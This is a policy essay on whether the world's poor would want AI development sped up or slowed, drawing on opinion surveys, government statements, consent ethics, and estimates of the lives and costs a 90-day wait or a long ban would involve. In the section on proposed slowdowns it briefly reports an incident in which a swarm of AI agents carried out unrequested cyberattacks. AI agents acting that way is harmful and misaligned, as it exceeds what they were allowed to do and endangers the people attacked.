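Advocates of speed say delaying AI would hurt the poor, and advocates of caution say the poor could suffer badly if something went wrong. Either side may be right about what is good for poor people, but neither usually has evidence of what poor people want. Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries whether they like AI, trust it or want rules for it, but have hardly ever asked how fast it should advance.

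### What people tell interviewers in person

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has some of the best data because it interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer countries it covered. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how adults in 25 countries felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. The percentages in the table come from interviews held between January and April 2025, except for the American figures, which date from June.

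| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | More excited | More concerned | Both equally | No answer on feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35 | 16 | 19 | 39 | 26 |
| Nigeria | 32 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| Kenya | 49 | 17 | 31 | 43 | 10 |
| South Africa | 34 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 10 |
| Indonesia | 43 | 14 | 32 | 49 | 5 |
| Brazil | 30 | 10 | 48 | 37 | 5 |
| United States | 5 | 10 | 50 | 38 | 1 |

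In every country in the table, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, though the gap was small in India and Nigeria. Indians and Africans were much less concerned than Americans but only slightly more excited. Many had no opinion, which is reasonable for people who had never heard of AI.

South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council also interviewed more than 3,000 people in person, in towns and villages and in their preferred language. According to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% knew very little about it. The 37% is close to Pew's 34%, so both figures are probably about right.

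Nearly 47% of the South Africans thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, and 40% leaned neither way. Some of the positive answers must have come from people who barely knew what AI was. People hoped it would bring better health care and more jobs. They also worried about scams and losing their jobs to machines, and they didn't want AI to care for patients without human supervision. Their hopes give the delay argument some support, because it relies on AI improving poor people's health and income. But people who hope for AI doctors can also want them checked before they are used.

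### Trust in governments

Support for rules on AI is common, but survey answers about who should make them are hard to interpret. Poushter and colleagues report that 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey. Yet more than half of Indians had heard nothing about AI or couldn't say whether they had. Among Nigerians, 79% trust the United States to regulate it effectively, 79% trust China, and 46% trust their own country.

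These answers probably reflect how people feel about governments more than what they think about AI policy. Across the survey, people who liked a country were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The 79% therefore doesn't show that Nigerians approve of how fast American companies are working.

### Who answers online surveys?

Online surveys find much more enthusiasm. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. In the 2024 AI Monitor, a yearly survey of about 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 80% of respondents in Indonesia and 39% in the United States agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on both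 surveys, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic.

The United Nations Development Programme surveyed people in 21 countries for its *Human Development Report 2025*. In the less developed countries surveyed, about two-thirds of respondents expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year, and 70% expected it to make them more productive.

These figures are unlikely to describe whole populations. Pew's interviewers found that 43% of Indonesians had never heard of AI and only 14% were mainly excited about it. Sampling probably explains much of the gap, though not all of it, because the questions differ. Ipsos warns that its samples in many poorer countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The employment figures have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that more than 80% of employees in India, Nigeria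 and Egypt used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, compared with 58% worldwide. That can't be true of everyone who works in India, where so many people farm or do casual labour, though it may be true of office workers who fill in online questionnaires.

TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports in its headline that 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians say AI matters daily. The figure comes from a Saudi foundation's survey in August and September 2025. Only a few months earlier, about a third of Nigerians had told Pew they had heard nothing about AI.

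Including the missing people would probably make the results less enthusiastic. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and people who were online almost constantly were more likely to be excited. In Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025), a face-to-face survey of 53,444 people in 39 African countries, only 18% owned a computer. People can also answer questionnaires on a phone, and Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) reports that phones are the main way people reach the internet in the seven countries it covers. But people with no internet connection can't join an online panel.

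The Global Dialogues, run by a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, collect more detailed views than most polls because participants write opinions in their own words and rate one another's. The project too recruits participants online, from dozens of countries. A 2026 survey by the charity Restless Development, with academics from Makerere and Cambridge universities, focused on young people in ten countries, including Sierra Leone and Uganda. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff.

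Even Pew's survey included no low-income countries among its 25, so nobody in Niger, Chad or Malawi took part. Gallup's 2026 World Poll may soon narrow this gap. Gallup has tested questions about AI for the poll and found that many people who know of AI but don't use it can give thoughtful answers.

### Views on speed and catastrophe

Ipsos's survey for Google (2026) comes closest to asking about speed. Respondents in 21 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa, preferred encouraging progress through AI to protecting the industries it disrupts. This is useful evidence against slowing AI to save jobs, but the question didn't offer the option of slowing it for safety, so we can't tell whether the same people would accept that. All the interviews took place online (Ipsos, *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline*, 2026).

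In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), 66% of women and 59% of men polled in Australia thought the introduction of AI was moving too fast. Australia is a rich country, though, and "introduction" covers chatbots in shops and schools as well as frontier models.

Surveys cover catastrophe even less often. In 2019 Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries for the World Risk Poll, many of them in person. More people expected AI mostly to help than mostly to harm people in their country over the next twenty years. The poll included poor people, but it took place years before ChatGPT, and the question didn't mention extinction. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam, now rank AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. They could be worried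 about jobs, scams or human survival, and each would call for a different policy.

Present evidence doesn't show whether the world's poor want AI development to go faster or slower, and most of them have never had the chance to say.

### Governments ask for access and a vote

Governments in poorer countries have said much more about what they want from AI than their citizens have. In February 2026 India hosted the first global AI summit held in a developing country. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 with a meeting about catastrophic risk, but the main themes in New Delhi were access and development. Dozens of countries endorsed a declaration that favoured spreading AI widely, mostly by voluntary means.

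In 2024 the African Union adopted an AI strategy for African countries to build up computing power, data and skills, use AI in farming and health, and guard against its risks. In 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for this. *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* (Khan, 2026) reports that ministers at an investment congress called for joint action to prevent the "colonisation" of advanced technology.

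In an interview excerpted in China Daily, the Chinese scholars Xu Xiujun and Jiang Tianjiao warned that poorer countries risk long-term dependence on foreign suppliers. They noted that the training data for leading models include little material in many of these countries' languages. They want developing countries to help write international rules as equals.

These are demands for access to AI and a share in control over it, not for speed. Suppose Kenya's government could have the next frontier model a year early on today's terms, or on the expected date with cheap access, good Swahili and a vote on the safety rules. Most of these statements support the second option. A government may also want speed, since earlier models become cheap earlier, but no one can cite it in support of the delay argument until it says so.

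Governments also don't always speak for their poorest citizens. A ministry that asks for data centres may be thinking of national prestige or of companies in the capital, while a family without electricity would probably have different priorities.

### China and the "Cold War playbook"

China reacted to the September 2026 call for a slowdown within two days. According to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", which TechRadar rendered as "Cold War tactic". The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and confrontation. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo also said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI "for good and for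 all".

The complaint was mainly about chips. Amodei had asked for a slower pace worldwide, but he also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw this as an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on those terms would look like.

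That is a fair objection to the plan, but it has little to do with people in poverty. China is one of the two leading AI powers and was defending its own position. Its government also does not deny the danger, since the head of its security ministry had recently called for faster work on preventing AI security risks.

Poorer countries might still share the complaint that they have no say in how fast AI is developed. If the United States and China agreed between themselves to slow down, Nigeria would have as little say in that decision as it has in the current race.

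### Häggström's taxi

People can object to someone gambling with their lives without asking them, even if the odds are good. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver stuck at a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström thinks AI companies are risking eight billion lives and have asked almost no one.

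The example is unfair to the companies in one respect, because they offer more than five minutes. Suppose one of three passengers is having a heart attack, and jumping would raise her chance of survival from 50% to 60% as long as the taxi doesn't crash. Jumping lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point each for the driver and the other two passengers, and raises hers by more than nine, so on average it saves lives. The driver still ought to ask, because three people would be risking their lives for hers, though they might well agree.

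Häggström accepts that medicine's strict rules on informed consent don't transfer easily to AI. If every person on Earth had a veto, one refusal would stop any large project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because people could no longer opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In the later essay criticising Bostrom, Häggström sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

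The voters would also have to know how much risk they were approving in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If 35 models in a row each carried a 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would be about 51%.

### The dying did not consent to delay

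An advocate of faster AI development can answer that a man with pancreatic cancer never agreed to a slowdown. If others need his permission to risk his life, it seems odd that they can take away his best chance of a cure without it.

Häggström could reply that people would be responsible for an AI catastrophe but aren't responsible for the cancer. But a government that forbids companies to look for a cure is also imposing something on the patient, so anyone who thinks launching the AI requires a public mandate should think a long ban requires one too.

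Still, voters who regret a slowdown can end it, but nobody could reverse a launch that had killed everyone. That is a good reason to demand a clearer mandate for the launch than for a short wait, though it's no comfort to the man with cancer, whose death can't be reversed either.

### Can anyone ask the whole world?

No institution can hold a world referendum, and many people live under governments that don't allow free elections. If consent is impossible to obtain, requiring it amounts to a ban.

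Doctors operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, on the assumption that the patient would agree. This exception covers patients who can't be asked in time. Bostrom compares superintelligence with heart surgery, but people with an average of 40 years left can be asked, so the exception doesn't fit them, though it is a better fit for people with only months to live.

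Measuring opinion is easier than holding a referendum. Afrobarometer interviews 1,200 to 2,400 people per country, enough to measure national opinion to within two or three percentage points. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people from 49 countries, chosen by lottery, to hear evidence and discuss it for weeks, mostly online. Although neither method gives anyone legal authority to launch superintelligence, decision-makers would learn far more from them than they know now, for much less than it costs to train a frontier model.

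Informing people is harder. Only 48% of Kenyan adults told Pew they had heard even a little about AI. Even if all of them had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, they would still have been a minority. In South Africa, most people who know about AI learned of it from social media, and only 4% through formal education.

### Mistaken wishes

People may also say no because they misunderstand the offer. Häggström expects the average person to reject even a small risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. An admirer of Bostrom's calculations could reply that such people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism, and strongly objects to paternalism that would risk everyone's life.

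Some refusals are based on errors. A woman who thinks superintelligence would bring nothing but a better chatbot has misjudged what she would be giving up. But if she understands that it might give her another 1,400 years and still won't accept a 1% risk to her children, her values differ from those assumed in Bostrom's model, and she has made no factual mistake. Errors can also lead people to support a launch, for instance when nobody has told them that some experts fear extinction.

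Experts disagree about the size of the risk, so they can't settle the matter by giving people a correct figure. They can explain the disagreement and ask how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. IDinsight's interviews in Ghana and Kenya show that researchers can ask people on low incomes about hard choices involving life and money, although GiveWell's warning about small probabilities would apply even more strongly to these questions.

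Even a world majority could ignore the worst-off, since the nine-tenths of humanity who live on $3 a day or more could outvote the rest. Switzerland deals with a similar problem by requiring constitutional changes to win a majority of its cantons as well as a majority of voters. A world vote on superintelligence could also require a majority among people in low-income countries. That rule would protect them from a gamble they rejected, but it would also let them block a launch that dying people elsewhere badly wanted.

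## Can the poor be helped without speeding up the most advanced AI?

One premise of the delay argument is that slowing frontier AI also slows the help AI could bring to poor people. If the two can be separated, a government could be cautious about frontier AI and still do a great deal for the poor. How far they can be separated depends on the kind of slowdown, and the proposals made in 2026 range from a two-week wait to a permanent ban.

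### Two weeks, ninety days or for ever

The mildest proposal is to build the tools for slowing AI without asking anyone to slow down yet. Employees of AI companies asked the American government in a July letter to help build these tools in case slowing ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes their reasoning that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together. Building those means delays no medicine, so the delay argument applies only if somebody later uses them.

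In September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn from them what could go wrong.

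His November essay outlined a law based on these ideas, including the 60-to-90-day wait. The wait restricts only the company's own AI research, so a malaria laboratory could use the new model from the first day. In practice, companies may also hold models back from outside users. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

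Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which it says helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Critics think this is far too little. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would gain about four months, not the year or two Amodei hopes for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85, when it should stop the car. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

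Others want superintelligence banned outright. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

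### What a 90-day wait costs

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15 million people die in 90 days, so a 90-day delay could cause at most that many deaths. The actual number depends on the share of those deaths that the delayed AI would prevent (a) and the share of that prevention that the delay would postpone (b), since a lack of clinics would hold up some of it anyway.

deaths due to the wait = 170,000 × 90 × a × b

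The last column of the table shows how much the risk of human extinction would have to fall to save as many lives, on average, among the 8.3 billion people alive.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Share of those rescues postponed | Deaths due to the wait | Reduction in risk that balances them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 15.3 million | 0.18 |
| A third | All | 5.1 million | 0.06 |
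| A tenth | All | 1.5 million | 0.02 |
| A tenth | A quarter | 380,000 | 0.005 |
| A hundredth | Half | 77,000 | 0.001 |

If companies waited 90 days after every new model, the total delay would be about six months, based on a linear extrapolation from Gould and Bostock's results for 14 and 60 days. That would double the numbers in every row.

About 1.2 million of the 15 million would be children under five. Most of these children die because they don't get remedies that already exist, so AI would probably prevent a small share of their deaths, and the wait would probably delay a small share of those rescues. If AI would prevent a tenth of their deaths and the wait delayed a quarter of those rescues, about 30,000 children would die because of the wait. That is 0.2% of 15 million, but it is still a great many children, and anyone who proposes the wait should be able to explain what safety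 researchers would do with the time.

A 30-year ban, by contrast, would postpone nearly every rescue, and at today's rate almost 1.9 billion people would die while it lasted. A district that gets its first refrigerators in 2036 loses nothing if a vaccine due in 2031 comes three months late, but it loses 25 years if the vaccine comes in 2061. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the ban would lead to about 190 million deaths. To save that many of the people now alive, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 2.3 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% can't justify the ban this way, but Yudkowsky, who thinks a rush would kill everyone, easily can.

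### Tools that can spread in the meantime

Researchers have tried out AI tools in Kenyan clinics and Nigerian schools. These tools run on older models, so governments, charities and companies could bring them to more places even if work on the most advanced AI slowed down.

Specialised medical AI also needs far less computing power than a frontier model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein system, took roughly 3 × 10^21 arithmetic operations. Under European Union law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, over 3,000 times as many. A frontier rule with a similar threshold would not cover AlphaFold 2.

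Small models can find drugs too. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to pick out halicin, a compound that cured mice of drug-resistant infections. Doctors still can't prescribe halicin. Developing an antibiotic costs a lot and earns little, and a stronger model would not by itself change that.

Saving lives by other means also reduces the number of people who die while waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk from launching it starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, halving everyone's yearly chance of dying lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 15, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 10%. Bostrom also suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because those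 years would carry less danger of death than ten years do now.

He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence will bring such a breakthrough quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread worldwide. Known remedies couldn't halve the world's death rate either, because so many people die of diseases of old age. But these remedies could come much closer to halving the death rate among small children in poor countries, the people the delay argument is supposed to protect.

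### $5,000 a life

GiveWell's leading charities hand out mosquito nets, malaria drugs and vitamin A, and pay small sums to parents who have their children vaccinated. In recent years, GiveWell has mostly estimated that these charities save a life for between about $3,000 and $5,500. At $5,000 a life, it would cost $1.9 billion to save as many people as would die because of the wait in the fourth row of the table.

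That is little money by the AI industry's standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, most of it in data centres and their chips. One per cent of that is $4 billion, which would save 800,000 lives at $5,000 each. Charities couldn't spend that much at $5,000 a life, because GiveWell directs only about $400 million a year and the cheapest opportunities would run out. But even at $15,000 a life, $4 billion would save about 270,000 people.

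Paying to speed up AI could be a much more expensive way to save lives. Suppose an extra $100 billion of investment brought superintelligence forward by 90 days. Under the assumptions in the fourth row, that would save 380,000 people at about $260,000 each. The cost per life falls to about $6,500, close to that of a good charity, only under the assumptions in the first row, where AI prevents every death at once. The comparison is unfair to AI in that investors, unlike donors, expect to get their money back, but it also leaves out any extra risk from going faster.

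Advocates of speed can reasonably reply that the world could fund aid and still develop AI quickly. Mosquito nets save children whether or not AI companies wait, so money for nets doesn't offset the deaths that a delay causes. The fair comparison is between slow and fast AI with the same aid, even though a slowdown with generous aid may well be better for the poor than fast AI without it. Still, the cost of saving a life through aid shows that poor people need not depend on the next model for help. For aid to count in favor of waiting, a government would have to link the two, for example with a levy on frontier training that paid for nets and nurses.

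AI companies and their foundations have promised large sums, but not mainly for remedies that already exist. In October 2025, OpenAI's foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, but didn't say how soon it would spend the money. Its first health plans were for research, such as creating data sets and funding scientists. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the pledge doesn't reserve any of it for global health.

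OpenAI's clearest contribution to care in poor countries is Horizon1000, a programme it announced with the Gates Foundation in January 2026. The partners promised $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. At $5,000 a life, charities recommended by GiveWell could save 10,000 people with $50 million, so the programme would have to save about ten lives per clinic to do as well. It might do so, but the trial in Nairobi found fewer errors but no clear benefit to patients.

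### Where the frontier and the clinic are connected

General models may end up doing most of the medical research. A small network can pick out a promising molecule, but a general AI could also read the literature, plan the experiments and find a cheaper way to make the drug. Much of the case for fast cures, including Amodei's, depends on general AI. If he is right about what it can do, specialised tools are a poor substitute, and a ban of several decades would deprive the sick of most of what AI could offer them, while a 90-day wait would only delay it slightly.

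Progress in the most advanced AI also makes older abilities cheaper. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) sent to GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023. Sixteen months later it released GPT-4o mini, which did about as well on many tests, for 15 cents per million. That price drop matters more to a clinic in Malawi than to a bank in New York. Progress in the most advanced models caused part of the drop, because developers train small models on the output of large ones and cut prices to compete with newer rivals.

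Some of the savings come from other sources, such as better chips and more efficient ways of running a model. A waiting period would not affect these, but the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would, since it also covers advanced computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Under such a ban, the tools poor countries already use might improve and get cheaper much more slowly.

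Investment also links help for the poor to the most advanced AI. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect stronger models, and the same data centres run older ones. If a pause scared investors away, new data centres would get less money, and so would the companies that adapt AI to African languages. But a slump can leave cheap equipment behind. Telecom companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and after they crashed, low prices for international links helped Indian firms sell services abroad. Unused chips might similarly make old models cheaper to run, at least until the chips wore out.

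Rules for frontier AI could also restrict useful products by accident. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition may already cover the models on sale. A clinic's AI assistant that gives medical advice, translates and writes letters could fall under a law meant for machines that might overthrow governments. The bill's new agency would oversee the destruction of anything that counted as superintelligence. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by defining frontier AI by computing power or by tests for specific dangers, and by exempting models already in use.

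### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, might do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. For example, AI development might move underground, to less careful countries, or into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Talk of a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the race, and a treaty could lead to cheating or to conflict over accusations of it. A state strong enough to enforce a pause might become more totalitarian.

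Others are political. A premature pause could make a later one harder to win. If governments ignore warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warnings. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and AI companies might unite in defense and sideline safety researchers.

AI capabilities could also jump suddenly when a pause ends, before society has had any practice with moderately capable systems. The jump would be larger after a longer pause, because chips keep improving in the meantime. If computing power per dollar grows by 30% a year, developers can buy about 7% more computing power for the same money after 90 days, but almost 14 times as much after ten years.

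Two other items on the list would affect poor people more directly. A pause might cause a recession, and when rich countries cut back, poor ones lose exports, aid and money from relatives abroad. People would also live for longer with dangers that better AI might reduce, such as new diseases or biological weapons made with existing AI.

Most of these objections are serious for a long ban but weak for a 90-day wait, which needs no police state and is unlikely to cause a recession. They are also presented without estimates of how likely they are. Bostrom himself says a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for instance by persuading governments to spend more on safety.

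The last item on his list is a short pause that becomes a permanent ban, which could turn the small losses from a 90-day wait into enormous ones. A pause that ends automatically unless lawmakers vote to renew it would guard against this better than one that ends only when a regulator is satisfied. The bill from Sanders and Casar is of the second kind, since its pause on advanced AI lasts until a department that doesn't yet exist has written its rules.
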